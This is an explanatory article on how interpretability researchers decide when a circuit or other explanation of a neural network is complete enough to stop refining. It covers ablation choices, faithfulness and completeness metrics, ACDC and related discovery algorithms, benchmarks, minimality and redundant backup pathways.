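# How interpretability researchers decide when an explanation is complete enough to stop

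## Four kinds of explanation and three ways to stop

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and nobody writes down what those numbers do. An interpretability researcher works backwards from the trained network to an explanation that a person can follow. The explanation is always smaller than the network, so at some point the researcher has to stop adding to it or cutting it down. A stopping rule is the condition for ending this work.

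What counts as "adding" depends on the kind of account, and four kinds are common.

### Circuits, labels, dictionaries and attributions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right answer, "Mary". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Roughly, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a last group copies the remaining name. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers credit with one behaviour. An edge is a connection that carries one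 component's output to another. Researchers can extend a circuit by adding one head or one edge. They still use this task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) chose it partly because its single-token answer is easy to score.

Labelling a neuron is a smaller job. A neuron is one unit of the network and produces one number per token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives the example of a neuron whose value is large on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. If raising that value also pushes the output towards blue things, and lowering it pushes the output away from them, "blue" is a fair label. Each time a researcher finds that the neuron also responds to something else, such as "navy", they have to lengthen the label and test it again. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to decide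 when their labels are complete.

That mixing of concepts is the main reason for training sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE rewrites the numbers at one point in the model, x, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction belonging to one dictionary entry, or latent. Each f is how strongly that latent is active, and for any one token nearly every f is zero. The offset b is fixed, and ε is the error, the part of x the dictionary doesn't capture. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used dictionaries with 64 times as many latents as x has numbers, and the error still accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. Here "more" means a larger dictionary or more latents active at once (the average number active per token is written L0).

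Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. If a classifier rates "The plot was dull but the acting was superb" as positive, an attribution might give "superb" a large positive score and "dull" a negative one. The analyst can extend the explanation by scoring more input features or by using more samples to estimate each score. As Barez and colleagues point out, the scores show which inputs mattered but reveal little about how the network used them.

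### Ablation and the choice of yardstick

When a network processes an input, its components produce numbers called activations. In ablation, researchers replace some of these activations and see how the output changes. They usually choose the replacement values in one of three ways.

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros. This is simple but crude, because later components may depend on a typical value that is far from zero. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names. A head's activation then still indicates that a name belongs in that position, but not which name.

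Resample ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". Copying in activations from a run on "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, since both prompts are English statements about a place. Mean and resample ablation can give different results even when they use the same inputs, because mean ablation inserts an average activation, while resample ablation averages the effects of many separate insertions (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023).

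Each of these replacements influences the result. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-tested published circuits and found that seemingly minor changes to the ablation procedure greatly affected the scores. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) lists the replacement value, the metric and the reference distribution among the choices that researchers still often leave implicit.

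The metric is the yardstick for the output. On the Mary-and-John task the usual one is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". GPT-2 small scores "Mary" above "John" on 99.3% of such prompts, yet it gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference ignores where the rest of the probability goes. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes in the whole distribution:

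KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over every possible next token t, with P the full model's probabilities and Q the circuit's. It is zero only when P and Q match exactly. If there were two possible tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the circuit gave them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence would be about 0.33 bits. Some researchers report more than one measure; *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) uses both KL divergence and task accuracy.

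### Faithfulness, circuit completeness and minimality

Let m be a metric such as the logit difference, averaged over many prompts. Write m(M) for the full model, m(∅) for the model with every component ablated, and m(C) for the circuit alone, with everything outside it ablated. Marks and colleagues define

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Subtracting m(∅) takes away credit for whatever the network scores without information about the particular prompt. Circuit completeness is the same ratio with the circuit's complement, everything the circuit leaves out, in place of C:

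circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Suppose the full model has an average logit difference of 5 and the fully ablated model has 1. A three-edge circuit running alone gives 4.4, so its faithfulness is (4.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.85. Ablating only those three edges gives 1.4, so circuit completeness is (1.4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.10.

The ideal scores are 1 for faithfulness and 0 for circuit completeness. Confusingly, a low completeness score means that the circuit is complete, because the behaviour disappears without it. *Query Circuits* (2025) describes faithfulness as a test of sufficiency and completeness as a test of necessity.

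Some circuits come close to both ideals. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found one in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using about 200 neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for a grammar task in which "The parents" should lead to "are" and not "is". Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains only 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time. A score of 0 for the complement is also not always a realistic target. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, *Query Circuits* reports complements scoring 0.1 to 0.2 on its own variant of faithfulness, about the same as randomly built circuits.

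Wang and colleagues introduced the completeness criterion, which originally required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after removing any subset of the circuit's components from both. The number of subsets doubles with each added component, so checking them all is impractical, and many later papers only ablate the whole circuit once.

They also asked for minimality, meaning that no part of the explanation can be removed without loss. For each head, they looked for a situation in which removing it changed the result, and every head made a difference of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Many researchers skip this check. Heimersheim and Nanda note that people typically claim to have found a sufficient set of components, not the smallest one.

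The word "completeness" has three technical meanings in this literature. Circuit completeness is the ratio above, with 0 as the ideal. Anthropic's graph completeness score applies to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model produced one output. It measures how much of the influence in the graph comes from features rather than error terms, and higher is better. In feature attribution, the completeness axiom requires the scores to add up to the change in the model's output from a baseline. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for both the circuit ratio and a requirement related to the axiom, that total attribution stay constant from layer to layer. Barez and colleagues use it more loosely for how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, so higher scores are better.

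### Whether more detail is always better

Miller and colleagues note that the entire network is trivially optimal on both faithfulness and circuit completeness, so simplicity has to count too.

Philosophers of science have had a similar argument about explanations in neuroscience. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025) quotes Carl Craver's norm that a good explanation describes "all and only" the relevant components and their organisation. Critics took this kind of view to imply that adding accurate detail always improves an explanation. *From mechanisms to mechanistic explanatory texts* (Kohar, 2018) sets out Craver and David Kaplan's reply that only relevant details help, and that relevance depends on a contrast between what happened and what could have happened instead. On their view, a complete explanation contains all and only the factors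 that bear on that contrast.

For GPT-2 small, the contrast is "Mary" rather than "John". A complete answer can leave out the machinery that makes the model write English or put a name in that position, because that machinery doesn't affect which of the two names the model writes. Mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names restricts the explanation in much the same way, because it preserves the information those sentences share. Explaining why the model wrote a name rather than a verb would require a different reference set and would probably produce a different circuit.

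Kohar objects that the possible contrasts are endless (a car is doing 90 km/h rather than 88, or 80, or standing still) and that scientists do not build a new model for each. Kohar would apply the completeness norm to the description of the mechanism and bring in a contrast only when answering a particular question. The description would still not need every detail. Boone and Piccinini, in *Mechanistic Abstraction*, likewise hold that even an ideally complete mechanistic explanation does not require maximal detail.

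But relevance is easier to define than to detect. Baumgartner and Casini use the kidneys as an example. Either kidney can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one has no effect, yet both are parts of the mechanism. A researcher who discarded every part whose removal changed nothing would therefore discard parts that belong in the explanation. Stopping too early is also risky. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) warns that incomplete mechanisms can produce a false sense of understanding.

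### Three families of stopping rule

The philosophical norm describes a finished explanation, but a researcher who is still searching needs something to check at each step. The stopping rules in use fall into three families. Suppose the same invented network has 32 edges, and a researcher adds them to the circuit one at a time, strongest first.

| Edges in circuit | m(C) | Faithfulness | Gain from last edge |
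|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | – |
| 1 | 2.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 4.40 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 4.60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 4.72 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 4.76 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

A fidelity threshold ends the search based on how closely the explanation matches the model. The threshold can be a target level or a minimum gain per step. With a target of 0.90, the search ends at four edges. With a minimum gain of 0.02, it ends at five, because the sixth edge adds only 0.01. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses target levels, adding neurons until both faithfulness and circuit completeness are satisfactory. The ACDC algorithm starts from the full network and prunes each edge whose ablation changes the metric by less than a threshold. Researchers choose the threshold mostly by judgement, and Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds may lack theoretical grounding.

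Researchers using a fixed budget stop at a preset number of edges, latents, iterations, samples or hours, however close the match is. With a budget of two edges, the toy search ends at a faithfulness of 0.70. The budget often depends on how much someone is willing to read, and researchers can impose it indirectly through a threshold. Marks and colleagues raised the cut-off for including a component so that one circuit would stay small enough to annotate by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21.

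Description length is the number of bits needed to state the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained, and the search stops where that total is smallest. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) spells out the motivating idea, that good explanations compress what we observe. Naming one edge out of 32 takes 5 bits. Suppose that recording the behaviour with no explanation takes 40 bits, and that this number falls in proportion to the explanation's faithfulness. Two edges then take 10 + 12 = 22 bits, three take 15 + 6 = 21, and four take 20 + 4 = 24, so the search ends at three. This result depends on the assumed 40 bits. At 160 bits, the minimum moves to four edges.

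So one search on one network can end at two, three, four or five edges. Researchers face the same kind of choice in the other practices. Someone labelling a neuron can stop when the label predicts its activations well enough, or after a set number of rewrites. Someone training an SAE normally fixes the dictionary size before training starts, though they may have compared several sizes first. An analyst estimating attribution scores can stop after a thousand samples or keep sampling until the scores settle.

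## Thresholds and size budgets in circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues found their 26 heads largely by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of that work with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). Later methods are often much faster, and many also stop differently.

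### How ACDC decides what to remove

Before running ACDC, a researcher chooses prompts that bring out the behaviour and a second, corrupted set that doesn't. For the Mary-and-John task, the corrupted prompts have three unrelated names (Alice, Bob and Charlie, for example), like the sentences that Wang and colleagues used for mean ablation. The researcher also chooses how finely to divide the network. If the nodes are attention heads (split by their different inputs) and MLPs, the blocks of neurons between attention layers, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The last choice is a threshold, τ (tau). ACDC then works as follows:

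1. Start with the whole network as the circuit, and order its nodes from output to input.
2. Take the first node and one of the edges leading into it. Replace the signal on that edge with its value on a corrupted prompt, which is a resample ablation.
3. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's, averaged over the prompts. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than τ, leave it out for good. Otherwise put it back.
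4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node. Stop after the last one.

With G for the full model, H for the current circuit and H′ for the circuit without the edge under test, ACDC removes the edge if

KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

The algorithm always makes exactly one pass, so τ affects how much of the network is left at the end of the search but not when the search ends.

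The best-known result concerns prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. On this "Greater-Than" task, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. However, Conmy and colleagues count 262 edges in that circuit, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of it. The run used τ = 0.01585 and replaced KL divergence with the task's own score, which is the probability of numbers above 17 minus the probability of the rest.

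Changing τ can change which kinds of component appear. On the Mary-and-John task, τ = 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among Wang and colleagues' 26. Lowering τ to 0.00398 gave a larger circuit with 443 edges. It included "negative" heads, which push against the right answer and which Wang and colleagues had also found, as well as several heads they had not reported.

Conmy and colleagues tried two other conditions for removing an edge, which work with any metric F. The first aims to match the model's score:

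|F(H′) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ

This condition permits a removal unless it takes the circuit's score at least τ further from the model's. If F is KL divergence, the condition is equivalent to the original one, because the model's divergence from itself is zero and KL is never negative. If F is the logit difference, the two conditions differ, and this one proved unstable. During one run of an early version of ACDC, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, against a reference value of 3.55. Suppose an edge adds 0.4 to the score. If ACDC tests the edge when the circuit is at 5.0, it removes the edge because doing so brings the score closer to 3.55. At 3.0, removal would take the score further away, so ACDC keeps the edge if τ is below 0.4. The result therefore depends heavily on the order in which ACDC tests the edges.

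The second alternative permits only small changes in either direction:

|F(H′) − F(H)| < τ

This ignores the full model's score. On the Mary-and-John task, it recovered the known circuit less well than KL divergence or even the ordinary rule with logit difference. Conmy and colleagues concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed metric they had tried.

### What the threshold guarantees

It would be natural to read τ = 0.01 as meaning that the circuit is within 0.01 of the model, but the rule only limits each step. Suppose ACDC removes r edges, and let Dᵢ be the divergence after the i-th removal. D₀ is zero, because the full network matches itself, and an edge that ACDC puts back changes nothing. The final divergence is therefore the sum of the increases:

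Dᵣ = (D₁ − D₀) + (D₂ − D₁) + … + (Dᵣ − Dᵣ₋₁) < rτ

If ACDC removes nearly all of 32,000 edges at τ = 0.01, the bound on the circuit's KL divergence from the model is about 320 nats (a nat, the unit used with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits). This is useless as a guarantee, because a circuit that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary for every prompt would be at most 10.8 nats from the model.

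An invented example with three edges and τ = 0.10 shows how the losses build up.

| Edge under test | KL before | KL without the edge | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 | remove |
| B | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.08 | remove |
| C | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.09 | remove |

Every removal passes, yet the final divergence is 2.6 times τ.

In real runs, the total divergence falls between τ and the bound. Conmy and colleagues applied ACDC to a small model with 1,377 edges that completes Python documentation. With τ = 0.095, it kept 34 edges and ended at a divergence of 1.2, about 13 times τ, against a bound of 128. With τ = 0.005, it kept 258 edges and ended at 0.33, which is 66 times τ, against a bound of 5.6. Presumably most removals add almost nothing to the divergence. But the total can't be worked out from τ alone, so a paper that reports τ should also report the total divergence.

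A simple remedy is to cap the total loss. In the three-edge example, a cap of 0.10 would allow the search to remove A but not B afterwards. *LAWFUL* (2026) uses this kind of cap in a search that starts from an empty circuit. At each step, the search adds the component that leaves the smallest shortfall in performance. It stops when the shortfall is at most (1 − τ) times a baseline score. Here τ is the share of the score to preserve, so at τ = 0.9 the circuit can lose no more than 10%, however many steps the search takes.

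The algorithm raises τ from 0.3 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, and each circuit contains the one before. At each level, it tries pruning the newly added components in eight random orders and keeps the smallest result. The cap controls the loss but doesn't guarantee the smallest circuit. *LAWFUL* claims only that no single component added at the latest level can still be removed.

### Choosing the size first

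ACDC is slow because every edge needs its own run of the model. The nine-head circuit took eight minutes on a high-end GPU, and runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates the effect of every edge at once:

score(e) = |(e_clean − e_ablated) · ∂L/∂e|

The score multiplies the difference between the edge's normal signal and its replacement by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the loss L is to small changes in the edge's signal. Scoring the whole network takes only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the two signals, which can be badly wrong. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between them, which is slower but more accurate.

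With a fixed budget, the researcher ranks the edges by score and keeps the top k, so the circuit's quality depends on the ranking. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found this in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* when they treated scoring and selection as separate problems. The usual greedy method starts at the output and works backwards, adding high-scoring edges that connect to the circuit so far. They replaced it with integer linear programming, which looks for the connected set of at most k edges with the highest total score.

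The new method achieved much higher total scores than the greedy one, but its circuits were only slightly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues suspect the scores do not track the edges' real importance closely enough. The scores are also noisy. When the researchers recalculated them on ten resamples of the Mary-and-John data, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges appeared helpful in some samples and harmful in others.

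Edge pruning uses a budget too, but it looks for edges that work well together. It learns a mask, with a value between 0 and 1 for each edge, by adjusting all the values at once to keep the circuit's output close to the model's. The budget takes the form of a sparsity target c:

1 − |H| / |G| ≥ c

With c = 0.94, at most 6% of the edges remain, or 1,920 out of 32,000. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) compared EAP and edge pruning at about this sparsity on the Mary-and-John task. EAP took 4 seconds and found a circuit with a logit difference of 3.13, while edge pruning took 2,921 seconds and reached 3.48.

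The circuits also had different parts. EAP dropped some of the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, because each scores low individually even though the task depends on them together. Gu and colleagues kept these heads by using EAP only for a lenient first cut and edge pruning for the rest, which took 1,579 seconds. They tested only one task on one small model, but the result shows that two circuits of the same size can support different accounts of how a model works.

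*IBCircuit* (2026) enforces a budget of k components by setting a threshold on their learned weights. It uses the lowest threshold that no more than k components exceed, and keeps those components.

### Pruning to a target loss

The opposite approach is to fix the performance and let the size vary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. They set most of the weights to zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string, and looked for the smallest circuit that reached a cross-entropy loss of 0.15 nats on each task. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

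To find the circuit, they trained a mask over the nodes to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for each node included. The resulting circuit often missed the target loss of 0.15, so they searched by bisection for the number of nodes that gave exactly that loss, adding nodes when the loss was too high and removing them when it was too low.

Using the same target loss makes it fair to compare circuit sizes. At the same loss, circuits in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues could make circuits as accurate as they liked by including more edges, so the size of any particular circuit depends on their choice of 0.15 as the target. But they found roughly the same ratio across a range of targets, so the conclusion that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits holds for other choices too.

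The target measures how well the circuit performs the task, which can differ from how closely it matches the model. If the full model had a loss of 0.02, a circuit with a loss of 0.15 would pass despite leaving out something the model uses. Before measuring the loss, Gao and colleagues rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores, and they say it is unclear whether this is justified in general.

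After the algorithm reached the target, the circuits still contained some nodes that had almost no effect, and the researchers removed these by hand. They spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. The string-closing circuit came to 12 nodes and 9 edges.

### Averaging over every size

All of these rules have a number that someone has to choose, and this makes it hard to compare methods. One method may look more faithful than another only because its user allowed it more edges. Conmy and colleagues dealt with this by running each method at many settings and comparing the results with hand-built circuits. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, do something similar for tasks where no hand-built circuit exists. They ask each method for circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and measure the faithfulness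 f of each one. They then combine the results into two scores:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The faithfulness curve plots the faithfulness of Cₖ, the circuit that contains a proportion k of the edges, against k. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under this curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a perfect score of 1, so 0 is best.

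The two scores measure different things. Methods score higher on CPR when they find the components that help with the task. CPR can go well above 1, because a circuit without the model's negative components can outperform the full model. Nikankin and colleagues report a CPR of 5.6 for Google's Gemma 2 2B on the Mary-and-John task, so the circuits scored the right name above the wrong one by a much larger margin than the full model did.

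CMD penalises departures in both directions, and *MIB* recommends it for explaining the whole algorithm, including its harmful parts. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD can penalise a method for correctly identifying strong negative components, because the method will include them in its small circuits, which lowers f and raises CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), the report on a competition based on the benchmark, keeps both scores.

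Averaging also gives most of the weight to large circuits. Half of the range of k is above 50% of the edges, and only a hundredth of it is below 1%, which is about 320 edges in GPT-2 small. A hypothetical method could recover nothing with circuits of up to 1% of the edges, match the model perfectly from 2% upwards, and have a CMD of only 0.009 + 0.005 = 0.014, assuming straight lines between the ten sizes. That would beat the best method that Mueller and colleagues tested on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, which scored 0.02, but the hypothetical method would be useless to anyone who wanted a circuit of 300 edges.

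Mueller and colleagues say their treatment of minimality is useful mainly for relative comparisons. It can help a researcher choose a method, but someone who has to publish one circuit still needs to choose its size. They could take the smallest circuit above some level of faithfulness, or the largest one they have time to study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) chooses ACDC's threshold τ using several criteria, including accuracy, KL divergence and an expected range of circuit sizes.

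### What exact minimality would cost

A less arbitrary rule might be to report the smallest circuit that passes a given test of faithfulness. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four meanings of "minimal" and illustrate them with a toy network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network combines the components' outputs by exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Component v₁ computes x₂. Components v₂ and v₃ both compute x₁, v₄ and v₅ both compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network's output is x₂.

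| Type of minimality | Requirement | Example | Tests needed for n components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | v₁ to v₅ | about log n |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ | about n² |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ | n, under a special condition |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit passes the test | v₁ | up to 2ⁿ by brute force |

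The second row shows why testing components one at a time isn't enough. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v₁, which performs the task on its own. Even this weaker property requires a lot of computation, since n² is about a billion for a network with 32,000 edges.

The special condition in the third row is that adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. If this holds, a single pass of removals is enough to produce a subset-minimal circuit. Ordinary fidelity tests may not satisfy this condition, because adding a negative component can lower the score. ACDC also never rechecks an edge it has kept, even if later removals have made that edge unnecessary.

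*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows that finding the smallest circuit is hard in multilayer perceptrons, which are plain networks made of layers of neurons. The basic problem is to find a circuit of no more than a given size that reproduces the network's output on one input. This problem is NP-complete, so computer scientists regard it as intractable in the worst case. It is even harder if the circuit must work on every possible input, and it remains hard in shallow networks.

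Adolfi and colleagues also rule out efficient approximation algorithms that always find a circuit within a fixed amount of the smallest size, or whose percentage error can always be made as small as desired. They leave open how hard it is to find a minimal circuit of any size, meaning one with no removable subset.

Quasi-minimal circuits, by contrast, are easy to find, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is well suited to finding them. This would explain why its circuits can contain so many unnecessary parts. These are all worst-case results, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. They are more hopeful about translating the NP-complete versions into logic problems, which have good practical solvers.

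Hadad and colleagues show the current trade-offs of requiring stronger guarantees. They searched for circuits in small image-recognition networks by removing components one at a time, as ACDC does, but with a cap on the total error. One version of the search checked the cap on sampled inputs. The other required a formal verifier to prove that the circuit stayed within the cap for every input in a continuous region around the samples.

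The sampled version took less than a second per circuit, while the proven version took 3 to 50 minutes. The proven circuits were only slightly larger. On one standard image set, they averaged 19.2 components, compared with 16.5 for the sampled circuits. But the sampled circuits stayed within the cap across the whole region in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the dataset. So a circuit that passes a fidelity threshold on the test inputs can fail it on almost identical inputs.

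The proofs can also help establish that a circuit is minimal. Hadad and colleagues verified circuits against changes to both the inputs and the replacement activations. Under some technical assumptions, adding components to a faithful circuit then could not make it unfaithful, so one pass was enough to find a subset-minimal circuit. These proofs are not yet available for large language models because current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art models.

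The method in *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees a circuit's stability rather than its size. It repeats the search with random deletions from the dataset and abstains on components whose place in the circuit is too uncertain. The resulting circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of edits to the dataset.

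## Why a circuit can pass a fidelity test and still be incomplete

A faithful circuit can produce a behaviour on its own, but the rest of the network can often produce it too. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that normally copy the remaining name in the Mary-and-John task, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They identified eight of these "backup" heads and guessed that they come from dropout, a training method that switches off parts of a network at random and so rewards spare capacity.

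### How a pruning search loses a working path

Suppose an invented network has four paths, A₁ to A₄, and its logit difference is

m = 1 + 2 × (A₁ and A₂) + 2 × (A₃ or A₄)

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if not. The full network scores 5, and the network with every path ablated scores 1.

A search like ACDC removes a part if doing so lowers the score by less than a threshold. Removing either A₁ or A₂ lowers the score from 5 to 3, so the search keeps both. It discards A₃ because A₄ is enough to keep the score at 5. Removing A₄ would now lower the score to 3, so A₄ stays. The final circuit of A₁, A₂ and A₄ has perfect faithfulness. But if a researcher ablates those three paths in the full network, A₃ still works and half of the behaviour survives.

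| Circuit | Score alone | Faithfulness | Score of the network without it | Circuit completeness (0 is ideal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁, A₂, A₃, A₄ | 5 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.0 |
| A₁, A₂, A₄ | 5 | 1.0 | 3 | 0.5 |
| A₁, A₃, A₄ | 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.0 |

A stricter threshold wouldn't help, because removing A₃ doesn't reduce fidelity at all. If the search had tested A₄ before A₃, it would have removed A₄ and kept A₃, with the same scores.

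### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* generalises this example by sorting connections into three types of gate. In an AND gate, the receiving component works only if all its inputs, like A₁ and A₂, are present. In an OR gate, any one input, like A₃ or A₄, is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately, so removing one takes away only its share.

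The gates a method finds depend on the direction of the intervention. Most circuit discovery uses noising, which starts from a normal run and replaces some signals with their values on a corrupted prompt. Noising reveals both inputs to an AND gate, because breaking either one breaks the gate. It can miss the inputs to an OR gate, because breaking only one has no visible effect. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and copies in normal signals. Restoring any one input is enough to turn on an OR gate, so denoising reveals all of them, but it can miss the inputs to an AND gate because restoring one has no effect while the other is missing.

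| Method | With noising | With denoising |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Finds AND and ADDER gates, and part of each OR gate | Finds OR and ADDER gates, and part of each AND gate |
| Edge pruning | Same as ACDC | Same as ACDC |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Finds AND and ADDER gates, but no OR gates | Finds OR and ADDER gates, but no AND gates |

EAP misses the whole OR gate because it scores each edge with all the others in place. Both A₃ and A₄ would score about zero, leaving a circuit of A₁ and A₂ with a faithfulness of 0.5. A faithfulness test would detect that mistake but not the one ACDC makes.

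The proposed remedy is to use noising and denoising together and minimise the sum of their divergences. Comparing the circuits that each method finds separately also identifies the gates. Only noising finds the AND edges, only denoising finds the OR edges, and both find the ADDER edges. The two circuits must be about the same size, or some ADDER edges will be mislabelled.

The researchers tested the supposed gates in GPT-2 small by removing one or two edges from each. For AND gates, removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two. For OR gates, removing one did very little damage. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing one. On the Mary-and-John task, the edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from components with the same function, as one would expect if they were backups for each other, while AND gates combined components with different functions.

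They then compared noising circuits with combined circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 edges, on three tasks. Ablating the combined circuits did more damage to the behaviour, especially when EAP was the underlying method. Faithfulness was about the same for both. A researcher who reported only faithfulness would see no benefit from the combined method, even though it had found more of the mechanism.

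### Faithful but incomplete circuits in a small language model

*Sparse Transformer*, from October 2026, shows how often faithfulness and completeness disagree in a model built to be easy to interpret. The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. In each layer, only eight neurons are active on any one token. The researchers built circuits for 16 prompts, with a budget of 50 neurons each. They measured faithfulness as the probability the circuit alone gave the right word, divided by the full model's probability for that word. They measured completeness as the probability that remained after ablating the circuit, divided by the same number. They used zero ablation for both.

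Fifteen of the 16 circuits reached a faithfulness of 0.95 within the budget, with a median of 12 neurons. At 20 neurons, 14 circuits had a faithfulness of at least 0.95, but only 11 had a completeness score of 0.2 or below, and ten met both thresholds.

In the per-prompt results, six of the 15 circuits would have completeness scores above 0.2 if a researcher stopped as soon as faithfulness reached 0.95. The most extreme case is the prompt "She brushed her hair and looked in the", which the model completes with "mirror". Three neurons are enough for a faithfulness of 0.96, yet ablating them leaves 90.5% of the word's original probability. Even with 50 neurons, the completeness score for this prompt stays above 0.2. The researchers attribute such cases to redundant pathways.

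### Removing the same parts from the circuit and the model

The backup heads are why Wang and colleagues' original completeness criterion compares the circuit and the full model after removing the same subset K from both:

incompleteness(K) = |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)|

A complete circuit should have a small score for every K. In the invented network, take the circuit A₁, A₂ and A₄ and let K be A₄. Without A₄, the circuit scores 3 and the full network still scores 5. The difference is 2 because something outside the circuit can replace A₄.

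A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues had to choose which ones to test. They tried random subsets, then whole classes of heads with the same function. Both gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. Finally, they built subsets one head at a time, choosing each addition to make the score as large as possible. This search found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit failed the completeness test it had passed on the earlier subsets.

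Wang and colleagues ran the same tests on a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the full model's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so a rule based on faithfulness would have chosen the simpler one. Tests on random subsets of heads and on whole classes were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But both circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search. The subsets they did badly on mostly mixed heads from different classes, and the researchers could not say what was missing.

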